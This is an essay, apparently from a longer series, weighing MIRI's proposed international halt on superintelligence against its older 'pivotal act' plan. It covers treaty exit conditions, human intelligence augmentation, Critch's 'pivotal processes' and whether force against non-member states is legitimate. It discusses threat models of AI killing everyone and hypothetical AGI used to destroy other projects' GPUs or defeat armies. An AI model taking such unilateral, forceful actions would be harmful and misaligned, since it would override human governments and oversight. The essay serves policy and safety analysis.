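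President Trump's position changed partly over the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. In principle, a treaty that held both countries to the same limits could meet this condition. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). MIRI's treaty would have Chinese inspectors living at American datacenters, which would make it one of the most intrusive forms of regulation any government has considered.

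Four days later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A Secretary-General cannot oblige countries to act, and they could manage the risks of AI while continuing to build it. Still, negotiations on such a framework would be a natural place for governments to promise, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, that they would stop if the others did.

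## What the time gained by a halt is meant for

MIRI does not want an international halt on superintelligence to be permanent, so someone would eventually have to decide when to resume development. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't favor a permanent halt in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars, and they guess that permanently holding people at their present level of competence would take draconian control of what everyone thinks and does. They also doubt that a permanent ban would work, because given enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or somebody would get around the rules. A halt therefore gives people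 limited time to find a safer way forward.

### When the halt would end

Under MIRI's 2024 strategy, development would resume only once smarter-than-human AI was far better understood and could be kept out of the wrong hands. The November 2025 treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would maintain the halt until AI development "can proceed without these risks". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, identifies a more specific condition that MIRI's team proposed, an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

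Older treaties offer little guidance on how a halt should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none that describes the conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. That is understandable, since nobody who signs a ban on biological weapons hopes to resume making them, whereas MIRI does hope that someone will one day build superintelligence.

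A good condition for relaxing the limits would track the real danger and be easy to check, but Finke points out that these aims conflict. Anyone can check whether a set date has passed, but that doesn't show that AI is safe, and companies could spend the final years before the date preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but companies would stand to gain or lose a lot of money from its decision, opponents of AI might press it to refuse even if the technology became safe, and governments might disagree with it about how to weigh unemployment against extinction.

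Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions. Countries could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a large datacenter. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice. The shorter notice would protect members from falling behind a country outside the agreement, but it would make the halt easier to abandon.

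### Why Soares and Yudkowsky want smarter researchers

Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, so a consensus among today's experts would not reassure them. They want to augment human intelligence first and leave alignment to the augmented people. Others at MIRI have more hope for ordinary researchers.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on the book's website, argues that researchers today cannot reliably tell whether they have solved the problem. It compares these researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they had learned how to turn lead into gold. Really knowing how to do it, by knocking particles out of lead atoms, ought to feel noticeably different from only thinking one knows, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Experiments eventually corrected them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect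 no second try with a superintelligence.

They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect a design to work only when it actually would. They cite Einstein as evidence that this kind of thinking is possible, because he worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground.

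Augmented people would also come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a group whose job is to create superintelligence might try to seize power. They think the risk is manageable if the group's members start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They present augmentation as the most promising of several options, and say that people who dislike it can still support a halt.

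The weak point of augmenting human intelligence is that alignment researchers mostly need good judgement, while IQ is the quality people know how to measure and therefore to increase. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on augmentation and favours it, collected the arguments against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One is that alignment depends heavily on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which correlate with IQ less closely than technical skill does. Another is that people who have always been the cleverest in the room may become overconfident. Selecting for test scores alone could therefore produce researchers who are cleverer but no better at recognising when their approach is wrong.

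Soares also argued that regulators would struggle to recognise when AI development had become safe. He therefore suggested that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on augmentation or brain emulation, where the risks are far lower and success is much easier to recognise. A failed treatment does not kill everyone, and an official can see whether someone solves harder problems after treatment than before.

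This is an advantage, but it postpones the hardest decision, which is whether ordinary officials should believe augmented researchers who say they have a safe design for a superintelligence. The officials may find it easier to judge the researchers' motives than a machine's, but they will be no better than today's officials at checking the design.

### The routes, and how long they would take

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen set a target of many people with abilities seven standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 205, which would occur by chance in roughly one person in a trillion. In a later essay, he also counts gains of 30 to 50 IQ points as strong augmentation.

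| Route | What it would require | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated embryo selection | Genetic predictions of intelligence, and several rounds of choosing the embryos that score highest | Decades to generations |
| Advanced embryo engineering | Growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, with many gene edits or repeated selection in the laboratory | 5 to 10 years of well-funded research, then 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up |
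| Gene editing in adults | Making a large number of edits safely in a living brain | A few decades, according to supporters |
| Whole-brain emulation | Scanning a brain in extremely fine detail and running it as software | MIRI gave no date, and one critic ruled out the next few decades |

Benson-Tilsen gave the figure of 5 to 10 years for a programme with $200 million to $1 billion to spend. He expects regulators to cause delays and few parents to use the technology at first. A commenter on *New cause area*, his appeal for more work on the subject, said a newborn takes 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Together these give 25 to 35 years before the first augmented researchers start work. A more sceptical reader guessed about 50 years, because doctors would probably want one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before trying anything stronger.

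Readers of MIRI's 2024 strategy disagreed about how much gene editing could achieve. One objected that intelligence depends on thousands or tens of thousands of places in the genome, and that no known gene lifts anyone above the normal range. Another answered that small effects add up, and that scientists already knew of enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, or two standard deviations. For an embryo of average potential, that is less than a third of the gain needed to reach Benson-Tilsen's target. The second reader thought more genetic data would increase the gain, but expected much less from editing adults.

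Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Besides gene editing, Benson-Tilsen mentions brain implants and signalling molecules as possibilities that could in theory arrive much sooner. Emulation would avoid the wait too, and people running as software could think much faster than they do now. But whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person inside it. An emulated person who ran at high speed, made copies and edited their own mind might also come to resemble the superintelligence that the halt is meant to prevent. In 2024 MIRI gave emulation as its example of what Soares and Yudkowsky had in mind, but by 2025 the two men were stressing biotechnology.

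MIRI has left the biological research to others. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the book's website, invites scientists, investors and regulators to contact MIRI, which offers to introduce them to one another. The page says that even if augmented people could not solve alignment, they might design better treaties, or speed up medicine so much that nobody would see much reason to gamble on superhuman AI.

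All this depends on a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even people well past Einstein's level probably could not align a superintelligence during an arms race, and that the work would take many such people years or decades.

### Wei Dai's earlier version

Wei Dai, who criticised MIRI's early plan to build an AI itself, proposed much the same thing long before MIRI. He recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that in 2004 he suggested the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning how to raise human intelligence once the technology allowed it. In 2011 he wrote that cloning and embryo selection were known ways to produce more people with IQs of 180 and above, so people could invest in those methods and try to delay all significant AI work until the children had become adult alignment researchers. Dai credited earlier writers with parts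 of the idea, including the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had discussed raising human intelligence in a 1993 essay.

Yudkowsky did not reply to many of Dai's posts. In a paper that Dai quoted in 2011, Yudkowsky had considered putting augmentation first and decided against it. One participant in the 2025 discussion called this a "fairly tepid rejection" and thought Yudkowsky was mainly saying that Friendly AI, the old name for aligned AI, was also a good idea. As Dai remembers it, the main disagreement was about speed. He thought MIRI was overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly.

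Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism discouraged others from working on augmentation, though he has no direct evidence. Another participant suggested a more mundane cause, having several times met people who assumed MIRI was already working on it.

MIRI's current plan of a halt followed by augmentation is close to what Dai wanted, so he deserves credit for seeing it early. But starting early on the biology would not have been enough without delaying AI, because a child conceived in 2011 would now be about 14.

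### Would more geniuses make things worse?

Steven Byrnes, who had partly defended MIRI's old plan against Dai, doubted that augmentation would change the outcome. He pointed out that the world already has geniuses and that most of them do not work on alignment. He thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. He starts by assuming that more geniuses would speed up all research about equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If augmented researchers double the pace of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 30, so dangerous AI still comes first.

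Byrnes looked for reasons why augmentation might favour safety. One was that people somewhat cleverer than today's AI developers might see that they should stop, but he found little connection between raw intelligence and good decisions about AI risk. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay similarly noted that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about the problem. Byrnes also did not expect a few thousand super-geniuses to end up in charge of countries or AI companies, since the cleverest people are not in charge of them now.

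Parents might select embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but Byrnes says the science for this does not exist yet. He added in December 2025 that even if it did, he saw no reason why parents would more often choose truth-seeking children who would reduce the danger than ambitious ones who would build AI.

Benson-Tilsen had answered this kind of objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), beginning with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. This argument is not very strong, as he recognises in his second essay. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could do harm.

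Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that making AI safe depends more on ideas than making it powerful does. People trying to build a powerful AI can keep experimenting and learn from each failure until one kills them, but those trying to build a safe one have to get the crucial step right by thinking, so they gain more from being able to think better. He also expects that if millions of brilliant people were curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify building AGI for that purpose.

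But Benson-Tilsen also gives good reasons to think augmentation could increase the risk. Many people can work on AI capabilities at once, and a new training method can be combined with dozens of existing designs. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why an approach cannot succeed, and each newcomer has to absorb those lessons before contributing. A large number of fairly clever people would therefore help capabilities more than alignment, which would gain mainly from the few who were extraordinarily clever. He still thinks augmentation reduces the risk overall, but he says he is not sure.

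A halt would change Byrnes's comparison, which assumes that people remain free to build AI. If the treaty worked, a gifted 20-year-old could not join a company racing toward superintelligence, and inspectors would notice anyone who gathered enough chips to compete with such a company. Theoretical work on better algorithms would be much harder to detect because it needs only an ordinary computer. Benson-Tilsen expects augmentation to accelerate this kind of work especially strongly. The first augmented generation could therefore put the most strain on the halt just as its members became able to help.

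### What ordinary researchers could do

Some people see no need to wait for that generation. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy thought it possible that ordinary people could solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Shared assumptions also held back physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought must carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but could not give up the old notions of space and time. Einstein gave them up and solved a problem that had looked intractable.

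Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show how rare the necessary ability is, while this reader uses him to show how much a new concept can achieve. Both are fair readings of the history. But Einstein was not augmented, and nobody in 1900 could have said whether physics lacked intelligence or ideas. Another reader proposed an easier experiment. Students routinely spend five or six years on their degrees, so someone could try training alignment researchers for that long before concluding that people are not clever enough.

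The two plans are compatible, because ordinary researchers would have at least 25 years to work while the children grew up. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear that these researchers would wrongly convince themselves they had succeeded. They also warn that people studying today's language models would probably learn how to build much more efficient AI long before they learned how to align it. Governments could guard against false confidence by refusing to lift the halt on the researchers' word alone, but it is harder to see how they would keep dangerous discoveries from spreading.

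### Could a halt last long enough?

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause the top priority but adds that "you still need an out", and guesses that having that out after 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by about a percentage point. Byrnes understands Yudkowsky to believe that a halt can gain the world perhaps a decade or two. If so, children conceived after the halt began would be too young to help, and ordinary researchers or adults with some faster kind of augmentation would have to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write of holding out for several decades.

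A halt of that length depends mostly on how well the ban on AI research works. According to the figures behind MIRI's treaty draft, 16 unregistered chips would need about 1,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, but algorithms become three times as efficient every year.

If the ban cut this progress to a tenth of its former speed, 30 years would bring three years' worth of improvement, a factor of 27, and the same chips would still need about 37 years. If the ban cut progress to a fifth, 30 years would bring six years' worth, a factor of 729, and the chips would need about 16 months. A ban that prevented 90 percent of algorithmic progress might therefore hold until the first augmented researchers were ready, but one that prevented 80 percent probably would not.

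Public support might give out first, because people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 1.9 billion over 30 years. Considering only the interests of people now alive, he assumes they have 40 years left on average and that an aligned superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, building it immediately gives them (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than the 40 they would get if it were never built, as long as *x* is below about 97 percent. MIRI's leaders put the risk at "upward of 90%", which could be above or below that threshold.

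That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer when the risk starts very high and falls slowly, and if the risk is extreme and hardly falls, the best choice in his model is never to build it. Leaving out future generations also favours speed, since they would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay.

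How long a halt should last depends on when safety research would make progress. In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that it goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers have real systems to study, so the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly. Soares and Yudkowsky expect little progress until augmented people are doing the research. If they are right, a delay of five or ten years would achieve almost nothing, and governments would have to ask for several decades.

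People who are old or seriously ill would find that hardest to accept. Bostrom notes that they have the most to gain from an early launch and would probably not live to see the end of the halt. Soares hopes that augmented people could provide many of the benefits expected from an aligned AGI, but on Benson-Tilsen's schedule the first of them would not start work until the 2050s.

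## Is an international halt a pivotal act restated or abandoned?

MIRI's 2017 plan already included a halt. If an AGI project had burned every GPU in the world, people could have started making new ones the next day, so the project's operators would have had to keep monitoring all other AGI work and stop it where necessary. Since 2023, MIRI has asked governments to do this instead, and its plan no longer includes an AGI.

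| | 2017 plan | International halt |
|---|---|---|
| End sought | An end to the acute risk period, then a good long-run future | The same |
| Who acts | One AGI project, well ahead of its rivals | Governments, starting with the United States and China |
| Is an AGI needed? | Yes, a limited one that its makers can control | No |
| Whose consent is needed? | Strictly, nobody's outside the project | That of both leading governments and later members, but not of countries that stay out |
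| Role of force | Varies with the act; the stock example destroys other people's chips | Sanctions and export controls first, military strikes as a last resort |
| How long it lasts | As long as the operators choose | As long as members keep to it, ideally for decades |
| What comes next | Work on alignment, perhaps by emulated researchers | Work on alignment, preferably by augmented researchers |

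The last row shows how much the two plans have in common. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalled that, from about 2016, MIRI wanted a limited AGI to stabilise the world, after which a team of researchers, probably running as software, would solve the full alignment problem. Soares and Yudkowsky still want people of more than ordinary ability to solve it, but they now hope to produce them by biological means.

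As the middle rows show, MIRI has moved from a plan that relied mostly on technical ability to one that relies mostly on political ability. A reader of AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), which criticised plans like MIRI's older one, described a trade-off between the two. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler who had taken over the world by political means would need no technical ability. Realistic plans need some of each, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other.

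The older plan also depended on politics. Another of Critch's readers asked what the AGI team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs. The reader argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy, destroy it if it could not defend itself, and rebuild the chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat the world's armies, and would then have to govern the world itself or persuade existing governments to go along. The reader did not think this was obviously easier than convincing governments in the first place. Someone replied that the AI might instead use propaganda, or release tiny machines that destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate, but offered these only as illustrations. The objection is a good one and favours the halt, because governments that had agreed to stop would not be trying to rebuild.

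### What MIRI kept

MIRI's wording suggests that it saw the halt as a new way to reach a goal it already had. In its 2024 strategy, it wrote that humanity might take on a megaproject "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". Ending that period had been the third step of the 2017 plan. In MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Stewart wrote that governments might "hit the brakes" on frontier AI long enough to find a realistic path forward.

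The essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that global regulation of hardware and data has to replace the pivotal act. Aligning a single powerful AI does not make anyone safe if other people can still build an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's answer was that the aligned AI would perform a pivotal act to stop them. The essay argues that AI companies do not seem to intend anything of the kind, so an aligned AGI would create a lot of value without reducing the risk of extinction.

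Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further in the discussion of Dai's post. He wrote that MIRI was still working on "a pivotal act in the form of an international AI ban", perhaps followed by a programme to augment human intelligence, and that he worked on pivotal acts all day himself. Habryka does not speak for MIRI, and his point was about the term, which he thought people often misread as a polite way of saying "take over the world".

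### Does a pivotal act need an AI?

The simplest argument that MIRI abandoned the idea of a pivotal act is that a treaty involves no AI. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?* on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant an act using powerful AI. The site does not quote him, and its report is hard to reconcile with Arbital's definition, which does not require an AI.

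Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, gave a slightly different account in the discussion of Dai's post. She wrote that MIRI thought at the time that a pivotal act required an aligned, task-directed AGI. She recalled conversations about whether a weaker form of nanotechnology might be enough, and said that her colleagues did not accept the idea. On her account, the AGI requirement was a belief about the world, which MIRI could revise without changing the meaning of "pivotal act".

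Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* also does not rule out a pivotal act without AI. He denied that any "weak" pivotal act existed, meaning one that people could perform with a harmless AI but could not "just go do" already. Governments can already sign a treaty without AI, so his argument does not apply to treaties.

But a treaty involves no AI to design, so the concept of a pivotal act loses one of its main uses, which was to help engineers work out how little their AI needed to be able to do. The concept can still help people judge whether a plan is large enough to save the world. By that standard, a halt counts as a pivotal act only if it greatly improves humanity's long-run chances.

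### When a delay counts

In June 2022 a LessWrong user called Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if someone pairs it with a plan for turning the extra time into a good outcome. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if a second plan would save the world provided that humanity survived six years past the arrival of AGI. Without a second plan, the delay would have to last as long as people needed it to, and the commenter said all of Yudkowsky's own examples were of this kind. Raemon replied that the people he had raised this with in person seemed not to have realized that they needed a plan for using the extra time.

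Arbital's card-dealing analogy shows why the second part matters. A red ace is a good superintelligence, and a black ace is a fatal one. The numbers below are invented, and in each case somebody eventually deals an ace.

| Case | Chance that the ace is red |
|---|---|
| No halt | 10% |
| A 30-year halt that changes nothing in the deck | 10% |
| A 30-year halt in which researchers make half the aces red | 50% |
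| The same halt, but with only a 1 in 4 chance of lasting long enough | 20% |
| The same again, if an early collapse leaves only 5% of the aces red | about 16% |

A halt that did not improve the chance of a good outcome a billion years from now would not be pivotal, though it would still be worth a great deal because billions of people would get 30 more years. Raising that chance from 10 to 50 percent would change the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a gain of just over three bits on the log-odds scale Yudkowsky used in "Death With Dignity".

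The last two rows include the possibility that the halt collapses. Let *q* be the probability that it lasts long enough. If a collapse returns the world to where it started, the chance of a red ace is 10 + 40*q* percent. If a collapse leaves things worse, for instance because more countries have joined the race, the chance is 5 + 45*q* percent, and the halt is worth attempting only if *q* is above about 11 percent. Arbital does not specify how large an improvement must be to count as pivotal. It counts a change from 10 to 90 percent but not one from 50 to 51 percent, and a rise from 10 to 16 percent falls between these examples.

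In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a more practical test. He said that destroying every chip factory on Earth would not be pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to build AGI on the old chips. Machines that melted the GPU farms and prevented anyone from connecting more than one GPU would be pivotal, because they would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to resume it. Dai doubted even the usual short version of the GPU example, in which an AI merely burns the GPUs. He thought the race would start again the next day, though he added that Yudkowsky never really had that task in mind.

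MIRI's draft treaty could produce either a temporary delay or something much closer to an open-ended suspension, depending on whether its research ban works. The treaty would restrict unregistered clusters to 16 chips, but if algorithms kept improving at their usual speed, clusters of that size would become dangerous within years. If the research ban failed, the treaty would therefore be like destroying the factories, an expensive delay that better algorithms would undo.

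MIRI also has to supply the second part of the plan. Stewart wrote of giving the world time to find "some realistic path forward", which expressed a hope of finding a second plan. Augmentation is a real candidate, but it depends on a new technology arriving on schedule, and the commenter who set out the two-part rule preferred open-ended delays because such assumptions often fail. Another commenter expected ten years to be enough because alignment would be much easier once people knew what AGI looked like. That is close to the supervised build-up in Plan A, and it would not work under a treaty that kept people from building anything like AGI.

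Campaigning for a halt is not a pivotal act, even if the halt itself would be one. A briefing for a senator is one small influence among many, like the paper on robotic trucks in Arbital's warning against stretching the term. Habryka's remark that he worked on pivotal acts all day makes sense as a description of his goal. A donor who thought it meant that each day's work was a pivotal act would be making the mistake the definition was supposed to prevent.

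### Critch's alternative

Critch argued against pivotal acts in the spring of 2022. He accepted that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that one group building a safe one was not enough. But he rejected the conclusion, which he had heard from at least a dozen people who meant it seriously, that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down everyone else's projects by force.

His main objection was that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intended to destroy its competitors' hardware would have to hire people who could accept being at odds with the rest of the world. These employees would distrust outsiders and later one another, and they would feel pressure to use their AGI before somebody stopped them. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race harder and take more risks.

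He also thought the argument wrongly assumed that the company had to do everything itself. The company would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described how many institutions might together bring about a change as large as a pivotal act. His example was a much more secure internet, protected by a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place. He thought a process was safer, because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier, because it would frighten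 fewer people. It also would not need a laboratory staffed by people willing to attack other companies. Critch wrote that a chief executive who employed such people would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the pulse devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening all such plans are, and that Critch's plan seemed less frightening only because it was vaguer.

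MIRI has since had to answer the same questions about its own proposal. It has said who would run the system, how inspectors would find the chips, and what would happen to a country that refused. By Critch's definition, the proposed halt is mostly a pivotal process, because the work would be split among chip makers, inspectors, police forces and intelligence services in many countries, and no single institution could do all of it.

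In other respects, the treaty is more like a single act. Critch wanted change to come piece by piece, but MIRI's draft would give governments 120 days to find and register every large cluster, and either China or the United States could block later decisions. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argued with Critch in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, distinguished unilateral from multilateral pivotal acts. "Multilateral pivotal act" is probably the best short description of the treaty, since several governments would make one decisive change together.

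Wentworth thought a unilateral act was far more feasible than one that required governments to agree. He compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. People knew what plagues looked like, nobody made a fortune from the research, and there were plenty of proposals for regulating it, yet the world had not banned it. He saw no reason why demonstrations of frightening AI would be more effective. Critch answered that Wentworth was considering the act but ignoring the effects of planning it. Wentworth replied that he had included those effects and that the difference in feasibility was still several orders of magnitude.

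Wentworth later wrote that he should lose some credit for this argument, though perhaps not much. There was still no ban on AI capabilities research, and he did not expect one, but over the previous year the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping it. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 for a similar reason.

Yudkowsky had been as sceptical as Wentworth. Critch suggested that humanity should develop ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, provided that AGI companies were not the ones planning to build them. Yudkowsky called this "obviously impossible in real life" and told Critch to try getting gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be much easier. The off switch that MIRI now asks for closely resembles Critch's suggestion. MIRI says its other options look even worse, but it has never claimed that Yudkowsky's objection was wrong.

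### One decisive change or many small ones

Some of the disagreement is about how people make complicated systems safe. One reader of Raemon's post wanted to drop the term "pivotal act" because, in the reader's view, it encourages people to look for heroic deeds. The reader argued that engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to another, rather than by a single strong intervention. The reader thought it more likely than not that developers would put more work into parts of alignment as their systems grew more powerful, because aligned systems perform better, but did not expect this to be enough by itself.

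Another commenter answered that AGI will destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without deliberate action. No one can tell from general rules about complicated systems whether AI is the exception.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that it is. He argued that stopping one coal-fired power station from opening makes the world slightly less warm, but shutting down 5 percent of AI research does not save 5 percent of the people, because everyone still dies a little later.

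This argument is compatible with the power station example, because the argument is about results and the example is about method. Together, a reactor's layers of protection also have to provide almost complete safety. MIRI's treaty has layers too, including chip tracking, limits on training, a ban on some research, inspections, espionage, and asylum for people who report secret projects. Raemon wrote in a later comment that he was not sure a single act was necessary, but he insisted that a set of measures must get the world out of the acute risk period, and said that many vague plans fail to do this even in combination.

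Having many participants also has drawbacks. One critic of Critch's proposal expected extra steps and actors to make a plan's flaws harder to see, and "design by committee" to slow projects that might otherwise have worked. The critic also pointed out that "safer" can mean two things. When American regulators blocked some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did far more damage. A treaty that lets either China or the United States block a tighter training limit runs the same risk.

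### Force against countries that stay out

Under a treaty, no company would attack its competitors, which would remove one kind of coercion that critics disliked. But the treaty's members would still be ready to attack a country that had never agreed to its rules. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the TIME op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, objected that attacking countries outside a treaty does not enforce it. Another asked whether a country that refused to sign the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly made biological weapons wouldn't also expect retaliation, possibly including military force.

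Critch's position is closer to MIRI's than his criticism of pivotal acts might suggest. He listed "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely" among the emergencies in which people might need to disable AI hardware. He objected to AGI companies planning attacks on such hardware, but did not rule out force against a state.

Yudkowsky defends the force as lawful, by which he mainly means that people could predict and avoid it. In a well-run country, citizens know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes, and they only have to learn the rules of a few authorities. He wants the same for AI. In his example, North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter. Diplomats would tell North Korea that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries would destroy the datacenter by conventional means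 unless North Korea shut it down.

MIRI's draft improves on the older plan because a country would know the limits beforehand and could end an attack by obeying them. A company whose GPUs were melted overnight under that plan would have had no warning and no chance to comply. Publishing the rules also addresses much of Critch's worry about secret intentions, although a government that expected a strike might still hide its project or hurry to finish it.

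But people can know how to avoid force without consenting to the rule it enforces. Yudkowsky admits this with his own example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest and gets little in return. The peasant can avoid violence by complying, but the law is still unjust. Similarly, a government that considered AI harmless would know how to avoid an airstrike but would still be obeying a rule it had rejected.

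He therefore needs a second argument, about who has the right to decide. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it can hurt people nearby, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries should make their own rules. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, it becomes a matter for international negotiation. This sensible principle explains why a country cannot treat a dangerous datacenter as its own affair, but it does not settle who should judge whether the datacenter is dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments would make most of that judgement, and they represent only about a fifth of the world's people.

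The same principle could have justified the 2017 plan, since an AGI team that burned GPUs would have been protecting people everywhere too. Someone who prefers a treaty has to believe that governments have a better claim to use force than a private project does. One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that being a state is what makes force legitimate, arguing that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking. Governments can also be lawless and unpredictable. By this standard, the treaty's legitimacy would depend on its restraints, such as proportionate force, public reasons and later review, and on whether powerful members obeyed them.

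Yudkowsky denies that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. He says that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could prevent every country from getting nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of the weapons for decades without such a dictatorship, and most people never had to deal with a nuclear inspector. He writes that for almost everyone, a rule against smuggling chips to build a superintelligence would add very little to the list of things they must not do.

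His comparison works best while dangerous AI needs rare and expensive chips. If better algorithms made dangerous AI possible on ordinary computers, enforcement would start to resemble the universal monitoring he had asked Critch about in 2022. Even then, the treaty would avoid one danger of the older plan, because no member would control a working AGI it could use for other purposes.

### Did the old plan make a pause harder to ask for?

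Wei Dai criticized MIRI's early plan to build an AI itself partly because serious mistakes could go unnoticed. He compared the task with cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a system is secure and somebody has found years later that an assumption was false. Cryptographers at least have thousands of outsiders looking for errors, whereas MIRI would have had a small team working fast and in secret. He also objected that MIRI would have built its own controversial views on ethics into the AI. A halt avoids both problems while it lasts, because nobody turns on such an AI. Both would return when somebody proposed ending the halt, though there would have been more time and, ideally, many more people to check the work.

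Dai also wrote that, besides encouraging other people to join the race, the plan made it very difficult for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention and resources. MIRI and its supporters had argued against his objections to defend the plan. He thinks that, as a result, people worried about AI never learned several good arguments for stopping that do not depend on alignment being technically hard.

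He cited an article about Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as evidence that MIRI encouraged the race. Legg came across the idea of AGI through a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

Steven Byrnes replied that Dai was combining two separate decisions by Yudkowsky, to try to build a friendly AI and to talk loudly about how important superintelligence would be. Byrnes thought only the talking could have done much to speed up the race. He guessed that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful and so had no reason to hurry. The talking also helped to create the field of alignment research, and in 2004 Dai himself had recommended publicising the dangers. Byrnes gave a fair answer about the race but said little about whether MIRI's plan made a pause harder to ask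 for.

Another participant argued that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to do it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai said he would judge MIRI less harshly if it had said the first half while pursuing its plan, but he could not recall it doing so before its latest change of strategy. He would not endorse the whole statement either, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. Every company in a race can use the same reasoning to justify staying in it.

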